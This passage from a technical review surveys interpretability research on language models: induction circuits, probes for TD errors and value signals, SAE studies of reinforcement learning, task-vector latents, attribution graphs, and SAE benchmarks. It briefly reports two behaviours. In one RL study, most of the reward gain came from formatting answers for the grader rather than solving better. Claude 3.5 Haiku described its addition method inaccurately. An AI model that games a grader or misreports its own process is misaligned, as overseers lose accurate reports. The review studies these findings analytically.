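*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (2026) offers a simpler explanation for the grid. An induction circuit consists of two kinds of attention head, the parts of a transformer that copy information between positions. Previous-token heads copy information about each token to the next position. Induction heads then find earlier occurrences of the current word and look up what followed them. On a random walk, the words that followed it earlier are always its neighbours, so copying those words is enough to make valid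 predictions.

Switching off the 32 strongest induction heads reduced the probability that Llama-3.1-8B gave to valid next words from about 0.90 to 0.40, but left the grid layout intact. Switching off the 32 strongest previous-token heads reduced the probability to about 0.30 and broke up the layout. Switching off 32 random heads reduced it only to about 0.85. The layout is therefore not enough for good predictions, and it seems to depend on the previous-token heads. These heads mix each word's vector with the previous word's, which is always a neighbour on the grid. In a simulation, the researchers gave the grid's 16 nodes random vectors and added to each one the average of its neighbours' vectors. Doing this once produced a recognizable grid.

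The same arithmetic applies to Demircan and colleagues' graph. If we ignore what all the nodes share, the pattern that separates the three communities is 1.6 times as strong as the next strongest pattern after one round of mixing, and 7.1 times as strong after four. The ratio after four rounds is close to the 7.2 of a fully learned successor representation with their discount factor of 0.99. A transformer that mixed neighbours in several blocks would therefore develop this layout gradually, as Llama did, without calculating any errors.

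Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025), in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*, prove a more general result for a simplified transformer. If attention at each word averages over words chosen by their place in the graph, many layers of this attention produce graph-shaped representations. They assume this form of attention rather than derive it, but find that it accounts for more than 70% of the attention connections in real models.

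Mixing doesn't yet explain why the grid appears only after many words, since previous-token heads are active from the start of a prompt. The head ablations also used a smaller Llama model, a different graph, and prompts without commas between the words. Testing a graph with one-way links would help separate the explanations. On a two-way graph, the words that can come before a given word are the same as those that can come after it. With one-way links they differ, and the successor representation describes only where the walk can go next, while previous-token heads mix in where it has just been.

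It is also unclear what models can do with such maps. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) found similar maps in three Gemma 3 models and OLMo-2-13B. The models usually continued a walk correctly when it was part of their own unfinished response. They did much worse when the same walk was in the user's message and a few formatting tokens separated it from the answer, although the maps were just as accurate.

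In a second task, the models saw a walk on a grid and then some examples of a rule, such as moving two squares down. On a 4-by-4 grid, they applied the rule correctly about 40% of the time. Some models exceeded 75% when the prompt gave every word's coordinates, so the rule itself was not the main difficulty. Lepori and colleagues conclude that the maps are largely inert, meaning that researchers can read them from the activations but the models make little use of them in a new task. Demircan and colleagues tested only next-word prediction, which doesn't require a map of the whole graph. Asking Llama for the shortest route between two words in different communities would test whether it can use its map.

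## Reward signals found in language models by other methods

If a language model uses TD errors, methods other than SAEs should be able to find them, perhaps most easily in models trained with reinforcement learning. Four relevant studies involve a probe trained on labelled examples, attention heads, transformers trained to estimate values, and an SAE applied at successive stages of training. None directly retests Demircan and colleagues' findings, because none uses Llama 3 70B or repeats their tasks.

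### Scoring each paragraph of a solution

In animals, dopamine neurons fire more when a reward is larger than expected and less when it is smaller. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, first released in February 2026 and since revised, describes a search for "dopamine neurons" in language models, along with "value neurons" that represent the expected reward. Each "neuron" is a single coordinate of the residual stream. Most of the experiments used versions of Qwen-2.5 trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems.

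The first version of the paper selected coordinates that were low when the model began confidently and failed, and high when it began doubtfully and succeeded. It then plotted examples of this pattern, but these are weak evidence because the coordinates were selected for showing it.

The revised version calculates a TD error for each paragraph of a solution. It estimates the value before and after the paragraph by having the model complete the solution several times from each point and taking the fraction of correct answers. If 3 of 10 completions are right before a paragraph and 8 of 10 after it, the value rises from 0.3 to 0.8. The only reward comes at the end and there is almost no discounting, so the paragraph's TD error is about 0.5.

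They then trained a small network, or probe, to predict this error from the model's average activations over the paragraph. They used only paragraphs whose error was above 0.3 or below −0.3. This filter reduces sampling noise, though with ten completions at each point, two estimates of the same 50% chance would still differ by more than 0.3 about 12% of the time. The filter also keeps the probe from learning from ordinary paragraphs that change the odds only a little.

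To find the dopamine neurons, the researchers removed the coordinates with the smallest probe weights. The probe's predictions stayed about as accurate when it used only a small share of the coordinates, but the others may carry the same information.

In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, predicted and estimated errors were modestly correlated, with a rank correlation that averaged 0.28 across layers. With cut-offs of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 instead of 0.3, it averaged 0.15, 0.27 and 0.19. The probe was still useful for choosing between next steps. When the researchers had three models write four candidates at each paragraph boundary and kept the one the probe scored highest, average accuracy on the MATH500 problem set was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for a random choice. A probe trained on MATH500 also helped Llama-3.1-8B on a different set of problems, raising accuracy from 90.7% with random choices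 to 94.4%. The models' activations therefore contain information about whether a solution is going well, though these results don't show that the models use it without the probe.

### The same formula for two different signals

Both studies use the term "TD error", but the values in the formula come from different places:

| | Llama 3 70B | Reward-subsystem study |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the values | Simulated Q-learning agents | The model's own success rate |
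| One step | A choice in a game or a move on a grid | A paragraph of a solution |
| Reason for an error | The agent's estimate was wrong, or the game changed | The paragraph went better or worse than average |
| Effect of practice | Errors shrink | Errors need not shrink |

Suppose a model solves a problem half the time. Its next paragraph is equally likely to contain the key idea, which raises the model's chance of success to 0.9, or to miss it, which lowers the chance to 0.1. The TD errors, +0.4 and −0.4, average zero because the starting estimate of 0.5 was correct. If the model tries the problem again from a fresh prompt, the errors will be just as large, since it has learned nothing from the first attempt.

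In the Two-Step Task, a Q-learner's first-step error grows and then shrinks as it learns, but nothing comparable should happen in Qwen's solutions. The dopamine neurons are therefore evidence that a model can represent progress toward a correct answer, but they do not confirm that Llama learns by TD updates.

It's also unclear how much the probe relies on simple properties of the text. A paragraph that completes a calculation probably raises the chance of success more often than one that restates the problem. The researchers could check this by training a second probe only on surface features, such as the number of equations in a paragraph and whether it states an answer.

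### What happened when the value neurons were zeroed

The value neurons came from a separate probe that predicts, before the model begins its answer, whether the answer will be right. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the researchers zeroed the 1% of coordinates with the largest probe weights, one layer at a time. Accuracy on MATH500 fell from 75.2% to between 1.2% and 37.0%, depending on the layer. Zeroing a random 1% left accuracy between 73.4% and 77.0%.

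Zeroing random coordinates is a weak control, because transformers have a few coordinates with unusually large values, and zeroing those could do much more damage than zeroing typical ones. The researchers therefore also tested several kinds of coordinates or weights that earlier work had identified as unusual. At layer 2, the most harmful of these lowered accuracy by 9.4 points, compared with 38.2 points for zeroing the value neurons. This makes it less likely that large values explain the whole effect, but the researchers still list them as a possible confound and call the intervention results preliminary. They also thank Nell Watson for an independent, pre-registered replication, but do not report its results.

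As in the robot experiments, the drop in performance shows that the coordinates matter, but it doesn't show what they represent. The probe may partly be predicting how difficult a question is. Across four models and two sets of problems, it separated right from wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.67, while question length alone scored 0.62. For the smallest model, question length did better than the value neurons on both sets.

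Unlike Demircan and colleagues, who switched off Llama's TD latents, the researchers did not ablate the dopamine neurons. In their closest test, they zeroed 20% of the coordinates in earlier layers, chosen by the value probe, and plotted the activation of one dopamine neuron. Its peaks and troughs moved, while zeroing a random 20% changed them little. Since zeroing only 1% had badly damaged the smaller model, the change could reflect general disruption rather than a specific link between value and TD error.

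Reinforcement learning does not seem to have created the value neurons. The researchers compared the top 1% of coordinates in the original Qwen-2.5-7B with those in two versions trained with reinforcement learning. Each set had about 36 coordinates, and the original shared roughly 16 with each trained version. The overlap (intersection over union) was about 0.28 to 0.29, where random sets would average 0.005. So some of the model's information about its chances of success was probably present after ordinary training on text.

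### Attention heads that respond to a reward label

In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) studied learning within a prompt, as Demircan and colleagues had. They gave a language model a task, scored its answer, and put the answer and score into the next prompt with an instruction to try something new or improve on the best attempt. After 50 rounds, GPT-4.1 had solved 90% of a set of arithmetic puzzles, compared with 49% for the best of many independent attempts. In a harder test of whether the scores themselves help, a smaller model had to reconstruct the abstracts of papers published after its training ended. It recovered 59% of the wording by one measure, compared with 44% for the best of 1,024 independent attempts.

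They examined Qwen3-32B's attention heads on a creative writing task to see how a model processes the scores. For each of 100 questions, they randomly labelled each of five earlier responses with a reward of 1 or 10. They measured how much attention each head in the last 32 layers paid to each response, then subtracted the attention it paid when all five rewards were 1.

Of 2,048 heads, 597 had a statistically significant correlation with the label, compared with about 102 expected by chance. Of the 597, 249 attended more to high-reward responses and 348 to low-reward ones. Significant heads were more common in the earlier layers tested, with about 30 per layer in the first six and 12 per layer in the last six.

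Because the labels were random, better writing cannot explain the result. But with 500 observations per head, a correlation of only 0.09 is statistically significant, and a label with that correlation would explain less than 1% of the variation in the head's attention. Song and colleagues also report no ablation of these heads, so the evidence that they contribute to learning and better answers is only correlational.

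The result also isn't specific to TD errors, because a model that finds its best past attempt and imitates it would also need heads that attend to high rewards. Prediction errors depend on expectations, so a reward of 10 should cause a larger error after three rewards of 1 than after three rewards of 10. Song and colleagues randomized each label separately, so their prompts should already contain both sequences, and they could compare the heads' responses. Calling the number a page number instead of a reward would test whether the heads respond to rewards or just to large numbers.

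### How attention could carry out TD updates

Wang and colleagues trained their transformers on policy evaluation, or estimating how much reward an agent will collect by following a fixed policy. They showed by proof and experiment that this kind of training can produce TD learning in a prompt.

This is possible because a TD update has much the same form as attention. An attention head compares the current position with earlier ones and adds up information from them, giving more weight to better matches. If each state *s* is described by a vector φ(s) and its estimated value is a weighted sum of that vector's entries, a round of TD updates changes the estimate by

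change in V(s) = α Σ δᵢ (φᵢ · φ(s))

Here δᵢ is the TD error of step *i* in the prompt, φᵢ describes the state where that step began, and α is the learning rate. The dot product measures how well the two states match, as in a simplified attention head, and δᵢ is what the head adds up.

In the two-episode example from the Two-Step Task, the first layer's increase of 1.8 at the apple is the sum of the errors at two matching steps, 9 each, multiplied by the learning rate of 0.1. The errors must then be recomputed for the next layer, which gives 9 − 1.8 = 7.2 at the apple and 0.99 × 1.8 = 1.78 at the start, where the error had been zero.

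In a network that works this way, the error for a past step changes from layer to layer. The Q-learner that Demircan and colleagues compared with Llama instead updates once per step, in order, so its errors at the apple are 9 and then 8.1. They also recorded Llama's activations only at the point just before each choice. Checking whether the errors at the positions of earlier steps change across layers in this way would test for this mechanism.

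Wang and colleagues' result shows what is possible after such training, but it does not show what Llama learned from text. It also does not cover Q-learning's search for the best next action, because policy evaluation involves no choice of action.

### Following one dictionary through training

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, used SAEs to study how reinforcement learning changes a model's weights and activations. SAEs trained separately at each stage of training would number their latents differently, making the latents hard to compare. The researchers therefore trained one TopK SAE on activations from all the stages and kept its dictionary fixed, so they could measure the average activation of the same latent before, during and after training.

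The main model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with 13 checkpoints saved over 600 steps of training on mathematics. It received a reward only if its answer was correct and in the required format, such as between answer tags. The SAE took the activations after layer 27, near the end of the model, as input and had 12,288 latents, with 32 active at a time.

Most of the change was in about ten latents. Those that became more active responded to arithmetic operators, mathematical formatting and breaks between paragraphs or steps. Latents for the people, objects and units in the problems became less active, as did some for connecting phrases.

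To test whether the formatting latents mattered, Du and colleagues added their directions to the original model's activations. They scored the answers both with and without requiring the wrapper:

| | Original model | Original model, steered | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and in the wrapper | 5.0% | 19.2% | 17.5% |
| Correct in any format | 27.5% | 33.3% | 30.8% |
| Uses the wrapper | 9.2% | 60.0% | 53.3% |

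Steering reproduced the entire gain in rewarded answers, and random directions did not have the same effect. The abstract gives the share recovered as about 80%, but the first row implies 114%. Most of the gain came from putting answers where the grader would find them. The small differences in the second row are within the margin of error. Another 2,000 training steps did improve the mathematics, raising accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% when answers in any format are counted.

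A separate set of latents seemed to matter for the arithmetic. Ablating these latents after reinforcement learning lowered accuracy on one set of word problems from 35.8% to 24.2%, while ablating a set of formatting latents changed accuracy by less than a percentage point. Activating the arithmetic latents in the original model recovered only a small part of the gain from reinforcement learning, so they appear to be necessary but not sufficient.

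Du and colleagues correlated each latent's average activation with the reward, and one latent that responds to paragraph breaks reached 0.93. This correlation was across saved versions of the model, so any latent whose average activation rose steadily during training would score highly, whether or not it tracks reward within a solution. They did not look for latents that track value or TD error.

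Their main measure could also miss a TD latent, because it would show zero change if a latent became better at distinguishing good paragraphs from bad ones but stayed just as active on average. They took these measurements at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any paragraphs to evaluate. The SAE also left about 52% of the variance unexplained, so a reward signal could be in the part it failed to reconstruct.

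### What an SAE adds to a probe

A probe learns from labels which combination of coordinates best predicts a variable. The probe for dopamine neurons has 32 hidden units, so on the 7-billion-parameter model's 3,584 coordinates it has about 115,000 weights to adjust. With that many weights, testing on new data is essential. An SAE learns its directions without the labels, so if one of them matches a TD error, the match did not come from training on the labels.

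For Llama, this advantage is smaller than it appears, because Demircan and colleagues used the TD error to choose the latent and reported its correlation on the same data. The dopamine probe's correlation is lower but is a fairer estimate, because the researchers measured it on problems held out from the probe's training.

An SAE is more useful than a probe when researchers don't know which variable to label. A value probe on Du and colleagues' model could have predicted which answers would earn a reward without revealing that most of the early gain came from formatting. With the SAE, the researchers found latents for that formatting, and steering with them showed that they could produce most of the change.

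When the variable is already known, researchers can use probes and sparse autoencoders to check each other. They could train a probe for TD error on Llama's activations in the Two-Step Task. They could then remove the probe's direction and the block 34 latent's direction separately, changing the activations by the same amount each time, and see which direction better accounts for how Llama learns from its rewards.

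## Features for the task set by a prompt's examples

### Moving a task to a new prompt

A few examples in a prompt can show a language model what to do, without any instructions. After "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", the model will usually write "slow". Researchers call this few-shot prompting. A prompt without examples, such as "fast →", is zero-shot.

Hendel and colleagues (2023) and Todd and colleagues (2024) independently found that a model's activations contain the task in a form that can be moved to another prompt. For antonyms, the usual method averages the residual stream at one layer over the arrows in many prompts. Because the prompts contain different words, the average loses most of what belongs to any particular pair. Adding this average, called a task vector, at the arrow in "fast →" makes the model more likely to answer "slow". A task vector is a good target for an SAE because,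 before looking for any latents, researchers already know that it changes the model's behaviour.

In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) used SAEs to find out what task vectors consist of. Their main model was Gemma-1 2B, a small open Google model with 18 layers. For each layer, they trained three dictionaries on about 150 million tokens of ordinary web text. One covered the residual stream and another covered the output of the attention heads. The third was a transcoder for the MLP, the part of each layer that processes every token position separately. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts the MLP's output from the MLP's input, so its latents describe a step of computation. The 23 tasks included antonyms, capital cities, verb forms, translation and picking one item from a list of four.

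### Cleaning a task vector

The obvious way to decompose a task vector, passing it through the SAE's encoder, works poorly. In Gemma-1 2B, this gave more than ten active latents on average, most of them irrelevant to the task, and the reconstructed vector had a noticeably weaker effect. An earlier post on the same project, *Extracting SAE task features for in-context learning*, describes a worse case in Phi-3, another small model, where the encoder gave about 100 latents. Most of the relevant ones were hard to find among latents that are active on a lot of text or on any repeated pattern.

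The SAE has trouble with task vectors partly because it was trained on single activations, while a task vector is an average of many. Suppose a latent's value before the cut-off is 3 on half of the antonym prompts and 0 on the rest, and the SAE discards anything below 2. The average is 1.5, so the latent disappears. However, Kharlapenko and colleagues got similar results when they encoded each activation first and averaged afterwards, so this can't be the whole explanation. The encoder's latents also have to reproduce the entire vector, and much of what a model represents at an arrow probably has nothing to do with antonyms.

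Vectors made by subtraction raise another problem. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) describes an SAE's output as a sum of directions in non-negative amounts. Subtracting the average activation on angry texts from the average on calm ones may leave a negative amount of an anger direction, for which the encoder can only output 0.

Kharlapenko and colleagues' method, task vector cleaning, tries to preserve the vector's effect instead of its exact contents. They start with the values that the encoder gives and treat them as adjustable weights θ. They add the weighted sum of the latents' directions at the arrow in 24 zero-shot prompts, then adjust the weights to reduce

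loss = −log p(correct answers) + λ(|θ₁| + |θ₂| + …)

A latent that helps reproduce the vector but doesn't help answer the prompts now only adds to the penalty, so its weight shrinks towards zero. Across several models and SAEs, cleaning removed 50% to 80% of the active latents while keeping the vector's effect. In Gemma-1 2B, it left 5 to 15 active latents for most tasks.

Cleaning is also a form of fine-tuning that optimizes for better answers, so a cleaned vector that works well doesn't prove that the model normally uses the latents in it. The post acknowledges this risk and suggests choosing latents by hand for their meaning, then tuning only their weights. Random starting weights did not work, which suggests that the method depends on what the encoder finds in the task vector. Cleaning may also do more than fit its own prompts, since a vector cleaned on single words lowered the loss on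 translating whole sentences to 14.7, compared with 18.1 for the original vector.

### Latents that execute a task and latents that detect it

The cleaned vectors contained what Kharlapenko and colleagues call task-execution latents, which are active just before the model must carry out the task. In web text, the antonym latent is active on the "and" in phrases like "hot and cold", before the opposite appears. The latent for translation into English is active between a foreign phrase and its English meaning.

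The researchers later found a second kind, task-detection latents, which are active on the word that completes an example. The antonym detector, for instance, is active on the second half of pairs such as "defensive positions and offensive positions". The table shows the share of each kind's activity that falls on each part of a few-shot prompt, averaged over the tasks.

| Part of the prompt | Execution latents | Detection latents |
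|---|---|---|
| Arrow | 89.8% | 0.0% |
| Output word ("cold") | 6.5% | 96.8% |
| Input word ("hot") | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| Line break | 0.5% | 0.0% |

This division partly follows from the method, because the researchers extracted execution latents from vectors at arrows and detection latents from vectors at output words. But the extraction didn't prevent a latent from also being active elsewhere.

The labels may be too specific. According to the post, the detector for the country-to-capital task is active on the names of capitals even where no country appears. The execution latent for turning "go" into "went" is active wherever a past-tense verb is likely to come next. "Predict a past-tense verb" would describe this latent better than "change this verb to the past tense", and something else must then supply the verb.

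### Steering one task with another's latents

To test the execution latents, Kharlapenko and colleagues added them one at a time at the arrow in zero-shot prompts, all at layer 12 and at the same strength, and measured the change in loss on 32 word pairs per task. Most latents that helped with one task did little for unrelated ones. The main exceptions were among translation tasks, where a single latent for translating out of English helped with several target languages. In the cleaned vectors, this latent appeared alongside latents for foreign text, which may specify the language.

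The main heat map of these results makes the latents look more task-specific than they are. The researchers rescaled each task's results to run from 0 to 1, set everything below 0.2 to zero and left out latents that had little effect on any task. A latent that lowers the loss by 5% could therefore look as strong as one that lowers it by 60%, if each is the best for its task. In the unprocessed results, which they also published, a task vector still typically contained only a few latents that clearly helped with its own task.

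Subtracting the latents had much less specific effects. When the researchers subtracted a latent at every arrow in prompts with 32 examples, Gemma often became substantially worse at tasks unrelated to that latent. As in the robot experiments, making the model perform a task is better evidence of what a latent does than making it fail, because Gemma is unlikely to give the opposite of a word by accident when nothing in the prompt indicates that it should.

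A zero-shot prompt has no completed example where a detection latent can be tested, so Kharlapenko and colleagues inserted a meaningless one, "X → Y", and added the latent at "Y". Again, most latents helped mainly with their own task. The change comes before the word that Gemma has to answer, so it must affect the later arrow, as the researchers' account requires. But the case for detection latents depends more heavily on the optimization, because the average vectors from output words usually had no useful effect before cleaning.

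### From detection to execution

Kharlapenko and colleagues traced the connection between the two kinds with a method called sparse feature circuits, which Marks and colleagues introduced in 2024. A circuit here is a set of latents that together produce a behaviour. Each node is one latent at one kind of token, such as the antonym detector at output words. The researchers used gradients to estimate how much zeroing each node would hurt the model's answers, much as Zhang and colleagues did for LLaVA's answer about Bolivia. They kept the most important nodes, zeroed the others and calculated

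faithfulness = (circuit's score − score with no nodes) / (whole model's score − score with no nodes)

If the average log-probability of the correct answer is −6 with no nodes, −1 with the whole model and −3 with the circuit, the faithfulness is 3/5, or 0.6. Circuits of 500 nodes reached this level on average. When the researchers ablated nodes only in layers 11 and 12, keeping 10 to 60 was enough. But they had to remove several hundred nodes from the intact model to seriously damage its performance. Several detection or execution latents often seem to do the same job, so the model doesn't depend on any small group of them.

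The circuits were fairly specific. When the researchers zeroed the top nodes for one task until its faithfulness fell to 0.3, most other tasks were little affected unless they were closely related to the first, as two kinds of translation are. In OpenVLA, by contrast, suppressing latents selected for one task impaired performance on another task just as much.

In the most direct test, Kharlapenko and colleagues paired each task's strongest detection latent with its strongest execution latent, then ablated the detection latent and measured the execution latent's activity. The execution latents became substantially less active, except in the tasks of naming a person's profession and putting a verb into its "-ing" form. The paper shows the size of the drop only as a heat map. The researchers held the attention patterns fixed, so the effect had to come from the information the attention heads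 carried forward, not from a change in which tokens they attended to.

The heat map also includes the effect of ablating other tasks' detectors, but those are probably inactive on an antonym prompt, so they are a weak control for the same reason as the least correlated latents in Llama. The circuits cover only layers 10 to 17, partly because the gradient estimates were poor in early layers. They begin about where the detection latents appear, so they don't show how Gemma recognizes that "cold" is the opposite of "hot".

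### What the two designs can show about an algorithm

Demircan and colleagues trained their SAEs on the tasks they were studying and searched for latents that matched a formula. Kharlapenko and colleagues used SAEs trained on web text, so a latent for antonyms had a recognizable meaning before anyone gave the model an antonym prompt. They also drew their candidate latents from a vector that already made the model perform the task. These choices make it less likely that a latent is a by-product of a narrow training set or matches the task only by chance.

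No formula gives the value that an execution latent should have. The experiments support an account in which the examples activate detectors, attention carries the information to the arrow, and the execution latents prompt the right kind of answer. This account doesn't explain how Gemma produces "slow" once it has been prompted for an opposite, or how it combines several examples. The second question would be easy to test. If Gemma combines evidence for each task across the examples, the antonym execution latent should become more active with each example and less active after a misleading one, such as "big → large". If Gemma uses only the latest example, the number of earlier ones should make no difference.

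The TD error formula can in principle distinguish Q-learning from planning, although other signals in the game can have similar values. A steering vector that makes Llama repeat a choice is compatible with either, so steering alone could not distinguish them.

The two studies may also concern different kinds of learning. Kharlapenko and colleagues point out that separate detection and execution latents make sense only if the model is identifying a task it already knows. Gemma's training data included antonyms, but Llama could learn which choices earned 9 points only from the game in its prompt.

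To combine the designs, researchers could average Llama's activations after better-than-expected results, subtract the average after disappointing ones, and check whether adding the difference makes Llama repeat its last choice. If it does, they could clean the difference vector with an SAE trained on general text, allowing negative weights, and compare the remaining latents with the TD formula on new runs.

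### Following an addition step by step

Transcoders have brought researchers closer to seeing a whole procedure. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) trained one with 30 million latents on Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced the model's MLPs with the transcoder, reused the attention patterns from the original run and added a correction for the transcoder's errors. They could then calculate how much each latent contributed to later ones and show these contributions in a diagram called an attribution graph. The companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, explains how to build one.

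For 36 + 59, the graph shows two parallel routes. In the approximate route, latents for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a latent for sums near 92. In the other, which is exact but covers only the last digit, a latent for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activates a latent for sums ending in 5. Together they determine the answer if the estimate of 92 is off by at most 4, because the sum then lies between 88 and 96, and 95 is the only number in that range that ends in 5. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, carrying the 1.

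Lindsey and colleagues plotted these latents' responses to all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. A latent for sums where one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 should be active on exactly 200 of them, so the plots can reveal missed cases as well as false alarms. Few latents in earlier sections had such a complete test.

The same latent was active in unexpected places, including a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Claude predicted the year 1995, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers replaced the latent for 6 + 9 with one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998, which has the same last digit as 9 + 9. The experiment comes close to Shi and colleagues' highest level of evidence, because an account based on plain sums predicted the result in a citation.

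A second example involves facts instead of numbers. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude activated latents for Texas, then latents for Austin. When the researchers swapped the Texas latents for California ones, it answered "Sacramento".

These are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues found the graphs satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. When they change a latent to check a graph, they also hold activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so effects before that layer match the graph's predictions by design. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answer, such as 1998 or "Sacramento".

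### Whether the procedure needs a learned dictionary

Some of the same steps can be found without a transcoder. *ADAG* (2026) cites work by Arora and colleagues, who traced neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and found a very similar path from city to state to capital. The agreement therefore does not depend on one company's model or one kind of dictionary, although people interpreted the graphs by hand in both cases.

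*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) suggests a reason for such agreement. The paper compares the latents of 13 open transcoders with the neurons of the MLPs they imitate, and finds that many latents have nearly the same input and output directions as a single neuron. In the second half of each model, these latents made up 14% to 59% of the active latents, and more than half in seven of the 13 transcoders.

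One of their examples is counting the characters in a line. Earlier work had found latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku that track this count, which helps the model predict where the line will break. Shabalin and Piotrowski found similar latents in Gemma 3 4B, and seven of the eight clearest ones at layer 20 matched a neuron. Transcoders did much better than neurons on narrow concepts. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder latent was most active on the right phrase 75.6% of the time, while the best neuron almost never was.

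*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) also studied addition through neurons. At layer 18 of a Llama model, 28 neurons, 0.2% of the layer's MLP neurons, wrote strongly to the directions that represent the sum. They fall into groups whose activity repeats every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 numbers. A neuron that repeats every 10 responds to the last digit, like the exact route in Claude, while one that repeats every 100 can represent a number's approximate size. When the researchers ablated every other neuron in that MLP, accuracy fell only from 95% to 86%. The other layers were still working, so measuring the 28 neurons' contribution also requires knowing how well Llama adds with the whole MLP removed.

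## Tests against known answers, untrained models and repeated training

### Games with a known board

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a model like Claude or Llama, so nobody can say how many of them an SAE has missed. For a model trained on a board game, researchers can list at least the features that describe where the pieces are. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained more than 500 SAEs on each of two small transformers, one trained on 16 million human chess games and the other on 20 million randomly generated Othello games. Both transformers seem to keep track of the board, though their training data contained only lists of moves. The chess model predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time, and linear probes can read the position from both models' activations.

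The researchers listed every statement of the form "there is a white knight on f3". Chess has 768 of these, one for each of 12 kinds of piece on each of 64 squares, and Othello has 128. They then scored each SAE in two ways.

Coverage measures how well single latents match the statements. A latent counts as "on" when its activation is above a chosen fraction of its maximum. Its precision is the share of "on" positions in which the statement is true, and its recall is the share of true cases in which it is on. The F1 score combines the two:

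F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Coverage takes the best F1 that any latent reaches for each statement and averages it over all the statements.

Board reconstruction tests latents in combination. For each latent, the researchers used 1,000 games to find the statements that were true at least 95% of the time when it was on. In 1,000 other games, they predicted that a statement was true whenever any of its latents was on, and calculated F1 for the whole board. The table gives the best scores.

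| | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe on the trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The SAEs do much better at reconstruction than at coverage, probably because their latents are narrower than the statements. Suppose three latents each respond to a knight on f3 in a different kind of position. Each fires only when a knight is on f3, but in just 30% of those cases. The best F1 for a single latent is then 0.46, but the three together cover 90% of the cases and reach an F1 of 0.95.

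The Othello coverage scores are less impressive than they look, because a detector that was always on would score about 0.4. Its F1 would be 2*p*/(1 + *p*), where *p* is how often the statement is true, and a given square holds a disc of a given colour about a quarter of the time, averaged over a whole game. Reconstruction excludes such detectors because their precision is too low. The difference in reconstruction between 0.08 and 0.95 is therefore much better evidence that the SAE found something the model had learned.

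Karvonen and colleagues also found latents for relations between pieces, such as a rook threatening a queen anywhere on the board. Zhou found no latent for a worker's distance from an excavator. The chess result suggests that SAEs can isolate a relation, at least in a model trained on a task where that relation matters.

Demircan and colleagues' search for TD errors comes closest to this design, because a formula gives the right value at every step. Their controls included other learners and an agent trained on random rewards, but not a Llama with random weights. The robot studies could use almost the same method, because a simulator like LIBERO has exact positions for the gripper and every object. Researchers could write out statements such as "the bowl is on the plate" and measure how many the latents recover. Grant and colleagues labelled whole tasks instead, which is why so many latents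 could match a concept by chance.

### Labelled birds and edited photographs

Some photograph collections have detailed, though incomplete, labels. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used two of them in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. CUB has photographs of birds with 312 labelled attributes, such as a striped belly, and COCO has everyday scenes with 80 kinds of labelled object. They trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 latents on the class tokens of CLIP and DINOv2, then looked for latents that were active when a label was present.

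Their procedure can match up to three latents to one label. It picks the latent that fits best, sets aside the labelled images that activate it, and picks the next latent to fit the rest, stopping early if another latent would not improve F1. The group counts as on if any of its latents is on. This works when each latent covers some of the cases, as with the knight on f3, but not when a label combines two features. If an SAE had one latent for stripes and one for visible bellies, a group meant to detect striped bellies would also be on for images with only one of those features.

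Latents that match a label well may still be responding to something that merely accompanies it. For example, latents for a spotted breast could respond to the forest where spotted birds live. Klotz and colleagues tested for this by having an image editor change one attribute of a bird or remove one kind of object from a scene. After checks by a classifier and by people, they had 2,933 pairs of bird images and 2,534 pairs of scenes.

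The score adds the net rate at which latents for the added attribute switch on to the net rate at which latents for the removed attribute switch off. Suppose the latents for the added attribute switch on in 40% of pairs and off in 10%, a net change of +0.3. If those for the removed attribute have a net change of −0.2, the score is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. Changing the photograph tests what a latent responds to, whereas ablation and steering test how the latent affects the model's output.

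Klotz and colleagues compared trained SAEs with two baselines: an untrained SAE with random weights, given the same CLIP vectors, and random activations. The matching score was clearly lower for both baselines, and the score on edited pairs was almost zero. The average monosemanticity score hardly differed. A fourth measure, which compares each image's nearest neighbours before and after encoding, was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

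Pach and colleagues compared SAE latents with CLIP's own neurons, which differ from latents both in training and in how often they are active. An untrained TopK SAE is a fairer control because it is as sparse as the trained one. The images that most strongly activate a random direction in CLIP's space can be similar because CLIP places similar images near one another. Some of the monosemanticity of a trained SAE's latents may therefore come from CLIP and TopK selection rather than the learned dictionary.

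However, the comparison averaged scores over all latents and dictionary sizes. In a dictionary of 128 latents with 32 active on each image, the average latent is active on a quarter of the dataset, so even a well-trained latent can't be limited to very similar images. Klotz and colleagues acknowledge that the monosemanticity score was not designed to rate a whole SAE. The experiment doesn't show whether the best latents in a wide trained dictionary score far above the best untrained ones.

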